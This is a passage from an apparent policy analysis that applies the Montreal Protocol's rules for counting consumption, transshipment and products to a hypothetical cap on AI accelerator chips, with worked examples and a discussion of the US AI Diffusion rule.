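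A delay makes the die method look even worse. Suppose the dies reach Taiwan in November, and the packaging company finishes them and sends them back in February. If the count starts at the die, Taiwan consumes 100 units in the first year and minus 100 in the second, though it installs none in either year. Its consumption is zero in both years if the count starts at packaging. Under both methods, the United States consumes zero in the first year and 100 in the second, which is correct because it has no usable accelerators until February. Avoiding the false figures for Taiwan is a good practical reason to start the count at packaging.

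### Shipments at sea on 31 December

Even when everyone counts correctly, a shipment may leave in one year and arrive in the next. Take the main example again, but suppose that the last 40 of Mexico's 690 units leave in December and reach the United States in January. Mexico subtracts all 690 from its own total, while the United States has so far imported only 650. Consumption for the year is:

- Taiwan 100
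- Mexico 10
- United States 650
- Malaysia 150
- Country D 50

Total consumption is 960 units, although Taiwan made 1,000. The other 40 are in transit at the end of the year and are not yet counted in any country's consumption. They enter the American figure in January. If nothing is in transit at the end of the second year, world consumption that year will exceed production by 40, and the two-year totals will match.

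In general, world consumption falls short of production by the increase in the amount in transit:

*Σ C = Σ P − ΔT*

*T* is the number of units in transit between countries at the end of the year, and *ΔT* is the change in *T* since the end of the previous year. In a steady trade, 40 units might be in transit at the end of every year. *ΔT* would then be zero, and the totals would match exactly.

The chip trade has not been steady. If Taiwan makes 1,000 units one year and 2,000 the next, and 4 per cent of each year's production is in transit on 31 December, then 40 units are in transit at the end of the first year and 80 at the end of the second. World consumption in the second year is 2,000 plus the 40 units that arrive from the year before, minus the 80 still in transit, or 1,960. The shortfall is 2 per cent of production and would recur every year that production kept doubling. This error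 is small, and harmless in one respect, because accelerators cannot be used for training while they are being shipped.

Buyers could enlarge it on purpose by having their suppliers ship in late December, a loophole the US Environmental Protection Agency foresaw for CFCs. The delayed chips would still count toward the importer's limit for the next year, so the importer would gain time but no permanent increase, unless it repeated this with a larger shipment each December.

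The agency's first proposal credited an export only on arrival, so the 40 units would count toward Mexico's consumption until January. Mexico's consumption would be 50, and the world total would again be 1,000. Mexico might object, because a delayed lorry would have raised its consumption to five times the usual figure.

Records from the ozone treaty suggest that shipment timing is a minor problem compared with others. Reported exports of controlled substances exceeded reported imports in every year from 2020 to 2024, by 361,375 tonnes in all. For 2024, the Ozone Secretariat lists exports of 642,927 tonnes and imports of 607,251 tonnes, a gap of 5.5 per cent. Shipments in transit could explain a gap of that size in a single year, but to explain the five-year total, the amount in transit would have had to grow by more than half a year's exports. Most of the total must come from something else,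 such as trade that one side did not report.

### Stockpiles

A country can also exceed its limit by holding goods within its own borders past the end of the year. Suppose a chemical plant makes five tonnes of carbon tetrachloride in December as an unwanted by-product. The parties have phased this substance out, so the limit is zero. If the company burns the five tonnes in an approved incinerator before the year ends, the country subtracts them and its production is zero. If the incinerator is busy until February, production is five tonnes in the first year and minus five in the second. The country has then formally exceeded its limit for the first year, although none of the chemical was ever for sale.

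Several governments gave explanations of this sort for exceeding their limits, and the parties discussed them at their eighteenth meeting. The text of *Decision XVIII/17*, from the Ozone Secretariat, describes four situations:

1. A country produced a substance and stored it for destruction in a later year, at home or abroad.
2. It produced a substance and stored it for later use as feedstock, at home or abroad.
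3. It produced a substance and stored it for later export to meet developing countries' basic domestic needs.
4. It imported a substance and stored it for later use as feedstock at home.

The treaty's Implementation Committee, which reviews cases of possible non-compliance, had already concluded that the fourth was within the rules. For the others, the parties asked the Secretariat to keep a record of the cases "for information purposes only", and left any new kind of explanation to the committee. They did not change the formula or grant a formal exemption.

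When the parties returned to the subject four meetings later, 12 of them had reported 29 such cases since 1999, according to *Decision XXII/20*, also from the Ozone Secretariat. The parties agreed that the committee need not follow up a case from the first three groups if the government reports that it has measures in place to prevent any other use of the stored chemical. A country with such measures still has to report the excess, but it can avoid the compliance procedure.

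Such cases are now few and small. For 2023, the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025) lists six, from the European Union, France, Germany, Israel and Spain. The following year's report lists five for 2024, from the same parties except Germany. In one of them, the EU's consumption of methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent, was 4.6 weighted tonnes and its limit was zero, because a by-product had yet to be destroyed. The only case reported so far for 2025 is 1.6 weighted tonnes of carbon tetrachloride in the Netherlands.

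A server factory could face a similar problem. If the Mexican factories finished 40 units in December but could not ship them until January, Mexico's consumption would be 50 instead of 10. If its limit were 10, Mexico could ask for the same treatment, on the grounds that the servers were for export and that Mexican law banned anyone from using them in Mexico.

Agreeing would be riskier for the other parties than it was with chemicals. Most of the Protocol's stockpile cases concern material that is due to be incinerated or fed into a chemical reactor, after which it can no longer reach the ozone layer. The Mexican servers would be finished machines that someone could use to train a model over the holidays and then export as promised. A rule for chips would probably need a time limit on storage and inspectors to check that stored servers had no power. Alternatively, the parties could give assembling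 countries a somewhat higher consumption limit from the start, to cover normal warehouse stock.

### How consumption can be negative

When a country exports goods it had stockpiled, its consumption falls in the year of export. If Mexico imports 700 units in the second year and exports 710, including the 10 it had kept from the first, its consumption that year is minus 10. Over the two years, its consumption is zero, which is correct for a country that installed none of the units.

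The European Union has reported negative consumption of ozone-depleting substances for years. The European Environment Agency's figures were −884 metric tonnes for 2018 and −387 for 2019. Its *Ozone-depleting substances 2021* (2021) gives −2,023 for 2020 and reports that the total in metric tonnes had been below zero every year since 2012. The agency's *Consumption of ozone-depleting substances* gives −469 for 2024 and −1,803 for 2025.

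The EU's consumption figure is negative because the EU makes and imports little for the uses that count, while companies there export and destroy chemicals that were added to its consumption long ago. Suppose a country imported 10 tonnes of CFCs in 1985 and put them into refrigerators. Its consumption that year was 10 tonnes. In 2025 it recovers six of those tonnes from scrapped refrigerators and destroys them, and it makes and trades nothing else. Its consumption in 2025 is minus six tonnes.

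Consumption can be negative under the European Environment Agency's formula because the formula counts only new substances in imports and exports but subtracts the destruction of both new and used ones. The Ozone Secretariat similarly explains that negative values arise when countries destroy recycled chemicals or draw on stockpiles for destruction or export.

Official sources agree that the EU's figure is negative but differ on its size. For 2025, the Ozone Secretariat puts it at −8,746 tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential, of which carbon tetrachloride accounts for −8,486. Belgium's calculated production of that chemical alone was −4,378, because it destroyed or exported for feedstock more than it made. The European Environment Agency uses the same basic formula but gives a weighted EU total of only −1,957 for the same year. The agency includes one halon that the Protocol does not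 control, but that can hardly explain a difference of nearly 6,800 tonnes, and it is not clear what does. A chip agreement would need to publish the adjustments behind each total as well as the total.

Weighting can change the sign of the consumption figure. Öko-Recherche's *Production and consumption of ozone depleting substances* reports slightly positive European consumption in 2012, in a series that appears to use weighted tonnes, while the Environment Agency's unweighted figure for that year is negative. The same could easily happen with chips. Suppose a country exports 1,000 older accelerators from its warehouses, each at the 4,800 performance threshold, and imports 500 H100s. Its unweighted consumption is −500 chips. The exports are worth about 303 weighted units and the imports 500, so its weighted consumption is about +197. The weighted figure is the better guide here because the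 country has gained computing power.

Negative consumption would also affect what a country could buy under a cap. Say Malaysia kept its 150 units in storage and has a consumption limit of 100 in the second year. If it sells the 150 abroad that year, it can import 250 new units and still be at its limit, since 250 − 150 = 100. This is fair because the 150 units counted in full when they arrived and Malaysia never used them. Its consumption over the two years is 250, the number of accelerators it has at the end.

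## Transshipment, re-export and hub countries

In the worked example, Malaysia imports 200 units and re-exports 50 of them to country D. Those 50 units could instead have passed through a Malaysian airport in transit, without Malaysia importing them. The Montreal Protocol has a reporting rule for each case. Both rules give the same consumption figures when countries apply them correctly, but they place very different duties on the transit or re-exporting country.

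### Two ways to report one shipment

The parties first considered addressing transshipment by amending the treaty, which would have bound only the states that ratified the amendment. In UNEP's *Decision III/13*, the third meeting of the parties sent a working group a draft paragraph on transshipment for Article 7, which covers data reporting. At their fourth meeting, in 1992, the parties instead adopted almost the same words as a clarification of the existing article, in UNEP's *Decision IV/14*.

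In a transshipment, goods pass through a third country on the way to their final destination. Under the decision, the country of origin reports the export, the country of final destination reports the import, and the third country reports nothing. An import followed by a re-export counts as two transactions. The country of origin reports a shipment to the intermediate country, which reports an import and then an export, and the country of final destination reports an import. In 1997 the parties restated the rule unchanged in UNEP's *Decision IX/34*, presumably because some governments were not following it.

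The 50 units give these figures under each rule:

| | Import and re-export | Transshipment |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports to Malaysia | 200 | 150 |
| Taiwan's exports to country D | 0 | 50 |
| Malaysia's imports | 200 | 150 |
| Malaysia's exports | 50 | 0 |
| Country D's imports | 50 | 50 |
| **Malaysia's consumption** | **150** | **150** |
| **Country D's consumption** | **50** | **50** |

Taiwan exports 900 units in total either way, so its consumption stays at 100. World imports and exports each fall from 1,640 to 1,590 under transshipment, because 50 units now cross one recorded border instead of two. In general, if *t* units pass through a country, it adds *t* to both its imports and its exports or to neither:

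*C = P + (M + t) − (X + t) = P + M − X*

Consumption totals are correct even if two governments record the same shipment differently, because each country adds only its own imports and subtracts only its own exports. For example, Taiwan might report 50 units as exports to country D, while Malaysia reports importing and re-exporting the same 50. The two governments' records of the trade would then not match, which would be a problem for anyone checking them against each other.

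The totals are wrong when a hub country records only the arrival or only the departure of goods passing through it. If Malaysian customs officers log 200 units arriving but treat the 50 that leave as transit and don't log their departure, Malaysia's consumption is 200 and the world total is 1,050. If they log the departure of those 50 but not their arrival, Malaysia's consumption is 100 and the world total is 950. The first mistake is probably more common, because many governments watch imports more closely than exports. *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), a study for the parties on monitoring trade in ozone-depleting substances, cites a review of nine developing countries, only three of which had any system for licensing exports.

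### Licences and repackaging

The Protocol requires parties to license imports and exports, but not goods in transit. A government that treats a cargo as a re-export must therefore license and report it twice, as an import and as an export, while one that treats it as a transshipment need do neither. Brack and colleagues suspect that governments often ignore the distinction, and that some call re-exports transshipments and leave them out of their reports. About 50 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 entered and left Mauritius in 2005, and the authorities could not find out which port it had gone to. Leaving out both the import and the export does not change the consumption figure, but it removes the record that an inspector would need.

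By 1998 the United States had banned almost all imports of newly made CFCs but exempted transshipments, so whether a shipment counted as a transshipment could decide whether it was legal. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore needed a test that customs officers could apply, and it set one out in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1998). A transshipment had to be a continuous journey from one foreign country to another, during which nobody repackaged, sorted or otherwise changed the condition of the goods.

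One company had asked about chemicals that it pumped from a tanker into tanks on shore and then loaded straight onto other ships. The agency accepted this because the package did not change while the chemical was in the country. But if workers moved a chemical from a one-ton container on the dock into smaller cylinders, the shipment became an import and a later export. The agency warned that repackaging could put the United States in breach of its consumption limit, which was zero for most of these substances. For goods sent on to another party, the formula would show a breach only if they left after the year had ended.

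This test works quite well for accelerators. A sealed crate moved from one plane to another in Singapore is a transshipment. If a distributor opens the crate and divides the contents among three buyers, the contents count as imports and re-exports. A server factory changes the condition of what it receives, so the Mexican trade in the example counts as import and re-export no matter how briefly the accelerators stay there.

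H200s bound for China are harder to classify because they have to stop in the United States for laboratory testing. According to Nvidia, the US government granted a licence for small amounts in February 2026, but the company had earned no revenue from it by the time of its annual report and did not know whether China would let the chips in. The chips' final destination is known from the start, which suggests transshipment under the 1992 decision. But the laboratory has to unpack its samples, and the EPA's test would probably treat at least those chips as imports. Even if half a shipment counted as transshipment and half as imports, the shipment would add nothing to American consumption once all of it had left. The parties would avoid some argument by deciding in advance that inspection alone does not turn a transshipment into an import.

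If country D had not joined the agreement, the label would also determine which country, Taiwan or Malaysia, lost the right to subtract the 50 units.

### Goods that wait or change buyers

The two labels give different yearly figures when goods stay in the hub past the end of the year. Suppose the 50 units reach Malaysia in November and leave for country D in February, with no other shipments in the second year.

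| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, if it imports and re-exports | 200 | −50 |
| Malaysia, if it is a transshipment | 150 | 0 |
| Country D, either way | 0 | 50 |

If Malaysia's limit is 150 units, the first label puts it 50 over in Year 1, so its government would prefer the second. Under the second label, however, no country counts the 50 units at the end of Year 1, because they are classed as in transit even though they are in storage.

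Brack and colleagues define transit to include goods that stay in a bonded warehouse, a store under customs control for goods that have not formally entered the country. Neither of the parties' decisions limits how long goods may stay there. A hub could therefore build up a large stock of accelerators that isn't counted in any country's consumption. Someone could also use them there, as with the finished servers stored in Mexico. A chip agreement would therefore need a deadline, say 60 days, after which stored goods count as imports, and a rule that any accelerator switched on for AI work counts as an import immediately.

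The decisions also assume that the final destination is known and stays the same. Suppose the 50 units leave Taiwan for country D, but the buyer there cancels 20 of them while the shipment is in a Malaysian warehouse, and a Malaysian company buys those 20. Taiwan's total does not change, because 900 units have still left the island. Country D reports 30 imports instead of 50. Malaysia has to report 20 imports from a cargo it had no duty to record on arrival. If Malaysia doesn't report them, those 20 units will be missing from the world total. Taiwan's report will still list them as exports to country D unless someone tells Taiwan about the sale.

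A change of owner makes no difference by itself. A trading company in Singapore could buy the 50 units in Taiwan and sell them to a buyer in country D while they are in the air. The decisions refer to countries that ship and receive goods, so Singapore has nothing to report unless the chips enter the country.

These are reasons to make hubs record transshipments too, even though the consumption formula doesn't use the figures. Belize took a similar approach to ozone-depleting substances. It required companies in its free trade zones to get a permit for each transshipment and report their trade three times a year, and it let customs officers inspect the goods. Brack and colleagues call this extremely valuable because Belize is a transit point for trade between Mexico, Guatemala and other parts of Latin America.

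### Free zones and trade statistics

Differing national definitions make the problem worse. Some customs codes reserve "transshipment" for goods that move from one ship to another in port and use "transit" for goods that cross the country by land. In the Netherlands, traders could move ozone-depleting substances between containers, and even between the ports of Rotterdam and Ostend in Belgium, while the goods remained in transit. Under the American test, some of those transfers would have counted as repackaging.

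United Nations guidance on trade statistics is broadly similar to the Protocol. It leaves out goods that only pass through a country and counts re-exports as part of exports, but it treats warehouses and free zones differently. It recommends a "general trade" system, in which goods count as imports when they enter a customs warehouse or free zone, unless they are only passing through the country. Some countries use a "special trade" system, which leaves out some or all of these places. A pallet of accelerators in a bonded warehouse could therefore count as an import in one country's statistics but not appear in another's. Governments that filled in their chip reports from ordinary trade statistics would have to say which system they used and correct for the difference.

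In free zones, governments suspend some customs duties and formalities to attract business. Malaysian officials told Brack and colleagues that the country's free trade zone counted as outside Malaysia, so the national order restricting ozone-depleting substances did not apply there, although enforcement officers could step in if they received information about illegal activity. Argentina required a licence for anything entering or leaving its free zones, which fits the Protocol better because the treaty does not let a party exempt part of its territory.

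With chips the gap could be large, because a company might build a data centre in a free zone and run chips there for years. Suppose 30 of the 150 units that stay in Malaysia go to such a data centre. If Malaysia treats the zone as foreign soil, it reports 120 units of consumption, and since no other country reports the other 30, the world total falls to 970. A chip agreement would have to define each country's territory to include its free zones, even if its customs law excludes them.

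### Singapore as a place to ship and a place to bill

A hub can trade large quantities and still report low consumption. Singapore reported consuming 6.6 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 2004, but customs data examined by Brack and colleagues show that it imported 2,008 tonnes of one CFC, CFC-12, that year and exported 2,043 tonnes, excluding trade with Indonesia. The consumption figure may still have been right. Singapore does not record transshipments, so these were presumably separate imports and re-exports that nearly cancelled out. But the figure alone gave no sign that Singapore was one of the region's main trading points. Brack and colleagues wanted more detailed trade data published for this reason, and a chip agreement should likewise publish each country's imports and exports as well as the difference.

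Singapore was a physical hub for CFCs, but most of Nvidia's Singapore revenue came from goods that were billed there and shipped elsewhere. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* attributes to Singapore $23.68 billion of Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. That is about 18 per cent of the total, and more than it attributes to either Taiwan or China. The figure reflects where Nvidia sent its bills. Nvidia explained in its annual report for that year that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing, and that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of revenue. On those figures, at least $21 billion worth of goods billed to Singapore went somewhere else.

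In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia began attributing revenue to the country where each direct customer has its headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). (The article says the old basis was shipping destination, which does not fit Nvidia's explanation of its Singapore figure.) On the new basis, the United States accounted for $149.6 billion of revenue in fiscal 2026, or about 69 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent in fiscal 2025 on the old basis. These two percentages are not enough to tell how much of the rise comes from the new method and how much from American companies buying more chips.

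The location of a customer's headquarters is an even poorer guide to where chips go than the invoice is. According to Nvidia, customers with headquarters outside the United States brought in 22 per cent of revenue in the quarter to April 2026, down from 42 per cent a year earlier, but the end customer and the shipping location may be in a different country from the headquarters. The share of chips that went to the United States could be higher or lower than the remaining 78 per cent, because American companies have data centres abroad and also buy through foreign server makers and distributors.

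In a hypothetical order, an American cloud company buys 1,000 accelerators directly from Nvidia through its purchasing office in Singapore. The accelerators go from Taiwan to a factory in Mexico, which builds them into servers and sends them to a data centre in Malaysia.

| Basis | Country that gets the 1,000 units |
|---|---|
| Billing address | Singapore |
| Customer's headquarters | United States |
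| Nvidia's shipping destination | Mexico |
| Consumption formula | Malaysia |

Shipping records would not be enough either, because Nvidia ships its chips only as far as the server factory. If a factory in Mexico exports the finished servers to Malaysia, the formula subtracts the accelerators from Mexico's consumption and adds them to Malaysia's, provided that customs officers count the accelerators inside the servers.

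Singapore should report nothing for this order. If its officials worked from company accounts and recorded both the purchase and the sale, the two entries would cancel, and only Singapore's gross trade figures would be wrong. If they recorded only the purchase, Singapore would appear to have consumed 1,000 units that never entered the country, and the world total would count them twice. A chip agreement should therefore base its trade reports on movements of goods and use company accounts only as a check.

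### Malaysia's permits

Malaysia's permit rules for AI chips, unlike the Protocol's rules, cover goods that only pass through a country. On 14 July 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin needed a permit, with immediate effect. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) presents the measure as closing a regulatory gap while the government considered whether to add these chips to its list of strategic items. AFP's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025) links it to illegal trade with countries such as China, and smuggling through hubs was already a concern in Washington.

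The rule in force is a directive under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, that section lets the ministry control unlisted goods where someone knows or reasonably believes that they may contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, a guide by another law firm, Rahmat Lim, describes the procedure. A company first checks whether its chips meet the directive's technical specifications. If they do, and the shipment might involve a restricted activity, the company submits an assessment form at least 30 days beforehand, and officials then tell it whether it needs a permit. A company with no reason for suspicion may therefore have nothing to submit, which makes the rule narrower than the ministry's announcement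 suggests. The rule is also broader in one respect, because Rahmat Lim points out that it applies to advanced chips from any country, while the announcement mentions only American ones.

Because the directive covers both transshipment and re-export, the distinction would no longer matter much to Malaysia's regulators for the 50 units in the example. That removes one reason to mislabel a cargo. But the directive wouldn't give Malaysia the data to calculate its consumption, because it covers chips that leave, and the formula also includes the 200 that arrive. The 150 that stay, including any in data centres that serve customers abroad, need no permit under the directive. A register built from assessment forms would also miss routine exports that raised no suspicion. Malaysia would have to extend the system to every import and export, and record the number and model of the chips each time.

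### The American attempt to allot computing power by country

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published what became known as the AI Diffusion rule, an attempt to limit the number of advanced chips most countries could get. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Taiwan, Japan and Britain, could generally get advanced chips in those countries without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Each remaining country, including Singapore, Malaysia and Mexico, received an allocation of chips.

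The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before companies had to start complying, so the allocations were never tested. The text is still useful because BIS had to decide how to treat chips that enter a country and then leave.

Each country's allocation was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the allocation was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have received up to twice as much. BIS would normally have approved licences until a country reached its allocation and then refused them.

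These figures did not limit a country's total stock of chips, because several kinds of purchase did not count towards them. An exception for small orders let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 units, without a licence. Companies that passed a security review could become "validated end users" with their own allowances. For a company approved to operate in one country, the allowance began at about 40,000 units in early 2025 and rose to 320,000 in 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips for such companies would not have counted against the country's allocation, so one approved company could have held over six times that allocation.

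Starting on 1 January 2025, BIS counted both exports and re-exports against the allocation of the country that received them. In American export law, a re-export is any shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, so a first sale from Taiwan to Malaysia is a re-export. If the chips later went from Malaysia to country D, that shipment would also be a re-export and would count against country D's allocation.

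It is less clear whether Malaysia would then have got its allowance back. In the rule's explanatory preamble, BIS wrote that chips would "no longer count toward the allocation" if they suffered attrition, and its examples included relocation and resale. On that reading, Malaysia's count would fall when chips left for country D, just as exports reduce consumption under the Protocol. Read literally, the wording would also reduce the count when one Malaysian company sold chips to another, which BIS can hardly have meant.

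The codified text, which has the force of law, contains no such sentence for country allocations. It directs BIS to add up the TPP of everything licensed to each destination since the beginning of 2025 and does not provide for subtracting anything. A BIS summary similarly describes the test as the total quantity exported or re-exported to a country.

Suppose Malaysian buyers receive licences for 40,000 units, and 10,000 of these later go to country D under new licences. Neither country has any other chips.

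| | Malaysia | Country D | Total | Left of Malaysia's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption formula | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 19,900 |
| Preamble of the US rule | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 19,900 |
| Codified tally | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 9,900 |

(The first row assumes, for comparison, that the consumption formula uses the same allocation over the same period.)

The codified tally counts 10,000 chips twice. It also counts licences rather than deliveries, so if a buyer obtained a licence for 5,000 units and then cancelled the order, the text has no provision for subtracting those 5,000 from the country's total. As written, the rule was therefore stricter than the limit on installed chips it was meant to be.

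It is hard to tell whether BIS left out the subtraction on purpose, but an oversight seems at least as likely as a deliberate choice. BIS put the sentence about relocation and resale into the codified rules for validated end users operating in a single country. Those companies had to report their inventories twice a year, so BIS would have known when their chips left. For country allocations, it planned to track progress from the purchase orders submitted with licence applications. But a company moving chips from Malaysia to country D would normally have needed a licence too, and BIS could have used that licence to subtract the chips from Malaysia's count.

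Under a BIS exception for manufacturing, chips that were only meant to pass through a country did not count towards its cap. Private companies could receive chips to build products, or store them in a warehouse before sending them to the final user. They had to record how many items entered and left each facility, and update the records at least every six months. They could not use the chips to train AI models. Companies from embargoed countries could not use the exception, and the finished products could not go to customers there.

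The exception would have treated Mexico's server factories in the main example fairly. They could have imported 700 units and sent 690 to the United States without using any of Mexico's allocation. Under the consumption formula, Mexico's total is 10, the number of units left in stock at the end of the year, while the American rule would not have counted even those. The record-keeping requirement in effect applies the same formula to a single building, where arrivals minus departures equals the change in stock. Inspectors could have checked that figure against the units on the shelves, which they can't do with a national total.

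Leaving out goods in transit at the start, rather than subtracting them later, keeps a hub from using up its allowance on chips that are passing through. It does not have to wait for them to leave before importing more. But the regulator has to trust companies' stated intentions. If a warehouse in Malaysia receives 5,000 units for onward sale and then sells them to a local data centre, someone has to notice and count them as Malaysia's. The exception set no limit on storage time, so a company could have delayed that count for years.

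The exception would not have helped with used chips. Suppose data centres in a hub buy 20,000 units a year, use them for a few months and then sell them all abroad. Under the codified tally, the hub would use up its allocation halfway through the third year, even if it never had more than 20,000 units at once. Under the consumption formula, its annual total would be zero if every chip left before 31 December.

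## Chips that cross borders inside servers

The worked example assumes that customs officers count the accelerators inside servers. The Montreal Protocol's definition excludes chemicals inside manufactured products, so the same rule for chips would exclude those accelerators. All the American consumption in the example would then be counted as Mexico's.

### Substances and products

A chemical counts under the Protocol if it is in bulk or in a container used only to transport or store it. Suppose a factory imports two tonnes of CFC-12, puts 200 grams into each of 10,000 refrigerators and exports them all. Under this rule, the factory's country has consumed two tonnes and the country that imports the refrigerators has consumed nothing, although the gas will eventually leak out there.

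Negotiators had considered counting products. According to UNEP, when the Geneva talks opened in April 1987, chairman Winfried Lang of Austria noted that delegations had become more willing to include manufactured goods in the formula for adjusted production. The subgroup's draft then left the parties to decide, some years after the treaty took effect, how to count products containing the chemicals or made with them. This provision was in brackets because delegates had not agreed on it. By September, UNEP's text of the treaty contained the exclusion of products, so the parties no longer had to decide how to count them.

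The treaty did not explain how to tell a product from a container, and an aerosol can is arguably both. Government experts discussed the definition in Nairobi in March 1988 and agreed on a test in The Hague that October, according to the *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989). The parties adopted the test in *Decision I/12A* at their first meeting, in 1989.

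A chemical counts if someone must transfer it to another container or piece of equipment before using it, because the first container is then only for storage or transport. It does not count if simply releasing it is the intended use, because the container is then part of a "use system". For example, CFC-12 counts in a cylinder for refilling air conditioners but not in a can of hairspray. The container's size makes no difference, as the decision lists cylinders as small as 0.4 kilograms as bulk containers and fire extinguishers on wheels as products.

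Some mixtures still escaped the limits because customs services classify them by use, and people sometimes mistook them for products, which the limits didn't cover. In 2002, the parties confirmed in UNEP's *Decision XIV/7* that a chemical in a transport container is a controlled substance whatever its customs code.

### The thousand units recounted

The next table applies the exclusion to the earlier example. Taiwan exports loose accelerators, Malaysia re-exports its 50 in the same form, and Mexico exports finished servers.

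| | Production | Imports | Exports | Consumption | Consumption if servers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Mexico | 0 | 700 | 0 | 700 | 10 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 690 |
| Malaysia | 0 | 200 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Country D | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **950** | **950** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

The total stays the same because 690 units disappear from both Mexico's exports and American imports. If *V* is the number of units a country exports inside products and *N* the number it imports inside products, then:

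*Consumption with the exclusion = C + V − N*

For Mexico this gives 10 + 690 − 0 = 700, and for the United States 690 + 0 − 690 = 0.

A production cap would still limit the world's supply of chips, but the American consumption cap would have no effect on data centres that bought their servers abroad. If the factories moved from Mexico to Texas, American consumption would rise from zero to 700, instead of from 690 to 700. If they moved to Taiwan, Taiwan would consume 800 units and the United States would still consume none.

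Limits based on such figures would be odd. If this year were the base, the United States would have a limit of zero and Mexico a limit of 700. American companies could import as many finished servers as other countries would sell them, but they could not import any loose accelerators for a factory in Texas.

The experts who met in 1988 saw a version of this problem. Many thought the Protocol's provisions for developing countries' "basic domestic needs" should not let those countries make more products containing CFCs to supply others. Some delegates read the phrase more broadly, to include developing countries' trade. If a chip agreement gave Mexico a generous limit, perhaps because it began building data centres late, American companies could likewise use that limit to fill their own data centres.

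The exclusion does less harm for CFCs than for chips. A gram of CFC-12 does the same damage to the ozone layer whichever country it is counted against, so counting it against the wrong one matters mainly for fairness. A national limit on chips is meant to restrain the computing power in a particular country, so a figure of zero for the United States would be useless.

### Where the line would fall

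Accelerators cross borders in several forms. Nvidia has sold the H100 both as a plug-in card and as a module that sits with seven others on a baseboard. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack that holds 72 accelerators in 18 trays. Manufacturers typically assemble and test the whole rack before delivery, so all 72 can cross a border inside one product.

The 1989 test was written for chemicals, but its question about further equipment works fairly well for hardware:

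| Form | What it still needs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Bare die | Packaging with memory | Outside the count, as it is not yet an accelerator |
| Packaged accelerator or module | A board and a server | Counts |
| Plug-in card | A server | Counts |
| Board with eight modules | Processors, power, cooling and a chassis | Probably counts |
| Tray from a rack system | The rack's power and cooling | Unclear |
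| Complete server | Electricity and a network | Does not count |
| Full rack | Electricity, cooling and a network | Does not count |

The board is hard to classify. It has to go into another piece of equipment, which suggests that its accelerators should count. But the parties' list of products includes polyurethane prepolymer, which a factory still has to turn into foam. A government could cite that as a precedent for calling a board a product. If Taiwan shipped Mexico's 700 units, 70 per cent of the world's chips, on boards and the parties accepted the argument, Taiwan's consumption would be 800 and Mexico's zero.

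Complete servers are harder to classify than they seem because they can be taken apart. Recovering CFCs from a refrigerator takes special equipment and yields a few hundred grams, but a technician can remove eight accelerators from a server without much trouble, and they are worth far more than the rest of the machine. A trader could install accelerators in a cheap chassis, ship it as a server and remove them on arrival. By the logic of the 1989 test, the chassis is then only a transport container and the accelerators should count, but a customs officer would have no way of knowing whether the buyer planned to remove them.

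If Taiwan put every accelerator into a server before export, its consumption would be 1,000 and every other country's would be zero. The consumption cap would then duplicate the production cap.

### Customs codes for chips and servers

Most customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System, whose six-digit codes are the same in every country that uses it. None of these codes is specific to AI accelerators. A packaged accelerator falls under heading 8542, for integrated circuits, usually in 8542.31, which covers processors and controllers, including those in washing machines. Customs officers often classify an accelerator mounted on a card or board under 8473.30, for computer parts and accessories. Servers commonly go under 8471.50, for processing units, whether or not they contain accelerators such as H100s.

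The same accelerator can therefore enter Mexico under one code and leave under another. Mexico's trade statistics alone are not enough to determine how many imported processors left again inside servers.

Countries can add their own digits to the international customs codes. In 2002 the parties to the Montreal Protocol urged every party to create separate national codes for the most commonly traded HCFCs, as recommended in 1999 by the World Customs Organization, which maintains the Harmonized System. A chip agreement could ask for the same for accelerators and for servers that contain them. Customs officers could then use the codes to find the right shipments, but declarations would still have to give the number and model of the accelerators inside.

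Products containing CFCs were harder to identify by customs code. The parties' list of these products, UNEP's *Annex D* (1991), has a column for the codes, but it contains only dotted lines. American rules on the legal website FindLaw list likely codes for each category, but only as a starting point, because someone still has to check whether the goods contain a controlled substance. Air conditioners made specially for cars and trucks had no separate code, so the rules list codes for vehicles that might contain them. A customs officer looking for AI servers under code 8471.50 would similarly have to check which goods contain AI chips.

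### What the ozone parties did about products

The exclusion gave companies a reason to make their products in countries that had not joined the treaty. A factory there could fill refrigerators with CFCs that no limit covered and sell them to parties without raising those parties' calculated consumption. According to the OECD, one purpose of the Protocol's trade measures was to prevent industry from relocating in this way.

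UNEP's *Article 4* therefore required the parties to list products containing the original CFCs and halons, and to ban imports of those products from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect. The list, Annex D, has six categories:

- vehicle air conditioners
- refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps
- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
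- prepolymers

The list in Annex D took effect on 27 May 1992, according to the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adoption of Annex D* (1993). A party that had formally objected to the list did not have to apply the ban, and personal and household belongings were exempt.

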